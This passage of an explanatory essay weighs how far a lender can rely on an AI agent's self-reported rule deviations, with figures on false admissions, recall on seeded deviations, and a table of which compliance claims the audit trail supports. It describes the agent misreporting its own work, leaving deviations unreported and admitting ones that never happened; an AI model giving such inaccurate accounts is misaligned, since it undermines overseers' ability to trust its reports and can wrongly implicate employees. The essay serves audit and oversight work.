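Admissions can do harm in the same way. If the agent reports that it skipped a document because an employee told it to, the employee may face discipline over something that never happened. An admission on its own has a 28.8% chance of being true, well below "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil cases. The employee needs the same access to the event log as the person making the accusation.

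People will probably be more tempted to trust such output as more institutions use AI to handle evidence. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* covers plans for British police to sort case files with AI. In it, the criminal lawyer Rebecca Smart warns of a culture in which "flawed automated outputs are treated as neutral and unchallengeable".

### Should anyone rely on self-reports?

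The best argument for relying on self-reports is that they help auditors find deviations. They require little more than one extra question per decision, and they cover every decision, while an auditor may check only one in a hundred entries that report no deviation. Admissions don't have to be right very often to be worth reading. About 29 of every 100 requests with an admission involve a deviation, compared with one in 100 requests chosen at random.

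Self-reports have the greatest advantage over random review where logs are least useful. If the agent reports 80% of its deviations under every rule, it breaks Rules 3 and 4 on 250 requests a year. Reviewers would have to read about 400 files at random to find one of these cases, but only three or four admissions under those rules. A lender that discarded the self-reports because most admissions are false would lose its best lead on the breaches that are hardest to find otherwise.

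The best argument against relying on self-reports is that their accuracy is easiest to measure where it matters least. The access list gives precise likelihood ratios for Rule 1, where the lender hardly needs the entries, but nothing similar exists for Rule 3. A lender that measures 80% recall on skipped documents could easily make the mistake of assuming the same recall for hidden influences. Paired files only partly answer this objection.

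Clean entries may also lead the lender to stop collecting better evidence. A manager who has 97,220 of them will find it hard to justify spending 333 hours checking 1,000. If the lender drops the check, it loses its main way of finding out how many entries are wrong, and the record will look just as good.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first depends almost entirely on admissions and the second on clean entries. The lender should follow up admissions, especially under Rules 3 and 4, and should not reduce any other check because an entry is clean. It would still get nearly all the benefit of the self-reports, but it could not present a year of clean entries as proof of compliance, since they don't really prove it.

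The table applies this to claims the lender might want to make. "Alone" means using only the audit trail, provided an outsider has held its hashes.

| Claim | Can the trail support it? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| "The trail contains 2,780 reported deviations for the year." | Alone | A count of the entries |
| "Nobody has changed this entry since the night of the decision." | Alone | A match with the outside hash |
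| "Every decision has a self-report." | With testing | A count of decisions from the payment and mail systems |
| "The agent opened only one document for this request." | With testing | The document store's access list |
| "No decision this year broke Rule 1." | With testing | A check of every request against the access list, and an agreed meaning of "two documents" |
| "The agent reports about 80% of its deviations." | With testing | Seeded deviations and a sample of clean entries; holds only for the kinds tested |
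| "This decision complied, because its entry is clean." | Not at all | Evidence about the decision itself |
| "The hospital note did not influence this refusal." | Not at all | Nothing in the trail can settle it; paired tests give only a rate |
| "Counting sick pay as income is allowed under Rule 3." | Not at all | A decision by whoever owns the policy |
| "The lender obeyed the law." | Not at all | A legal judgement about the policy as well as the agent |
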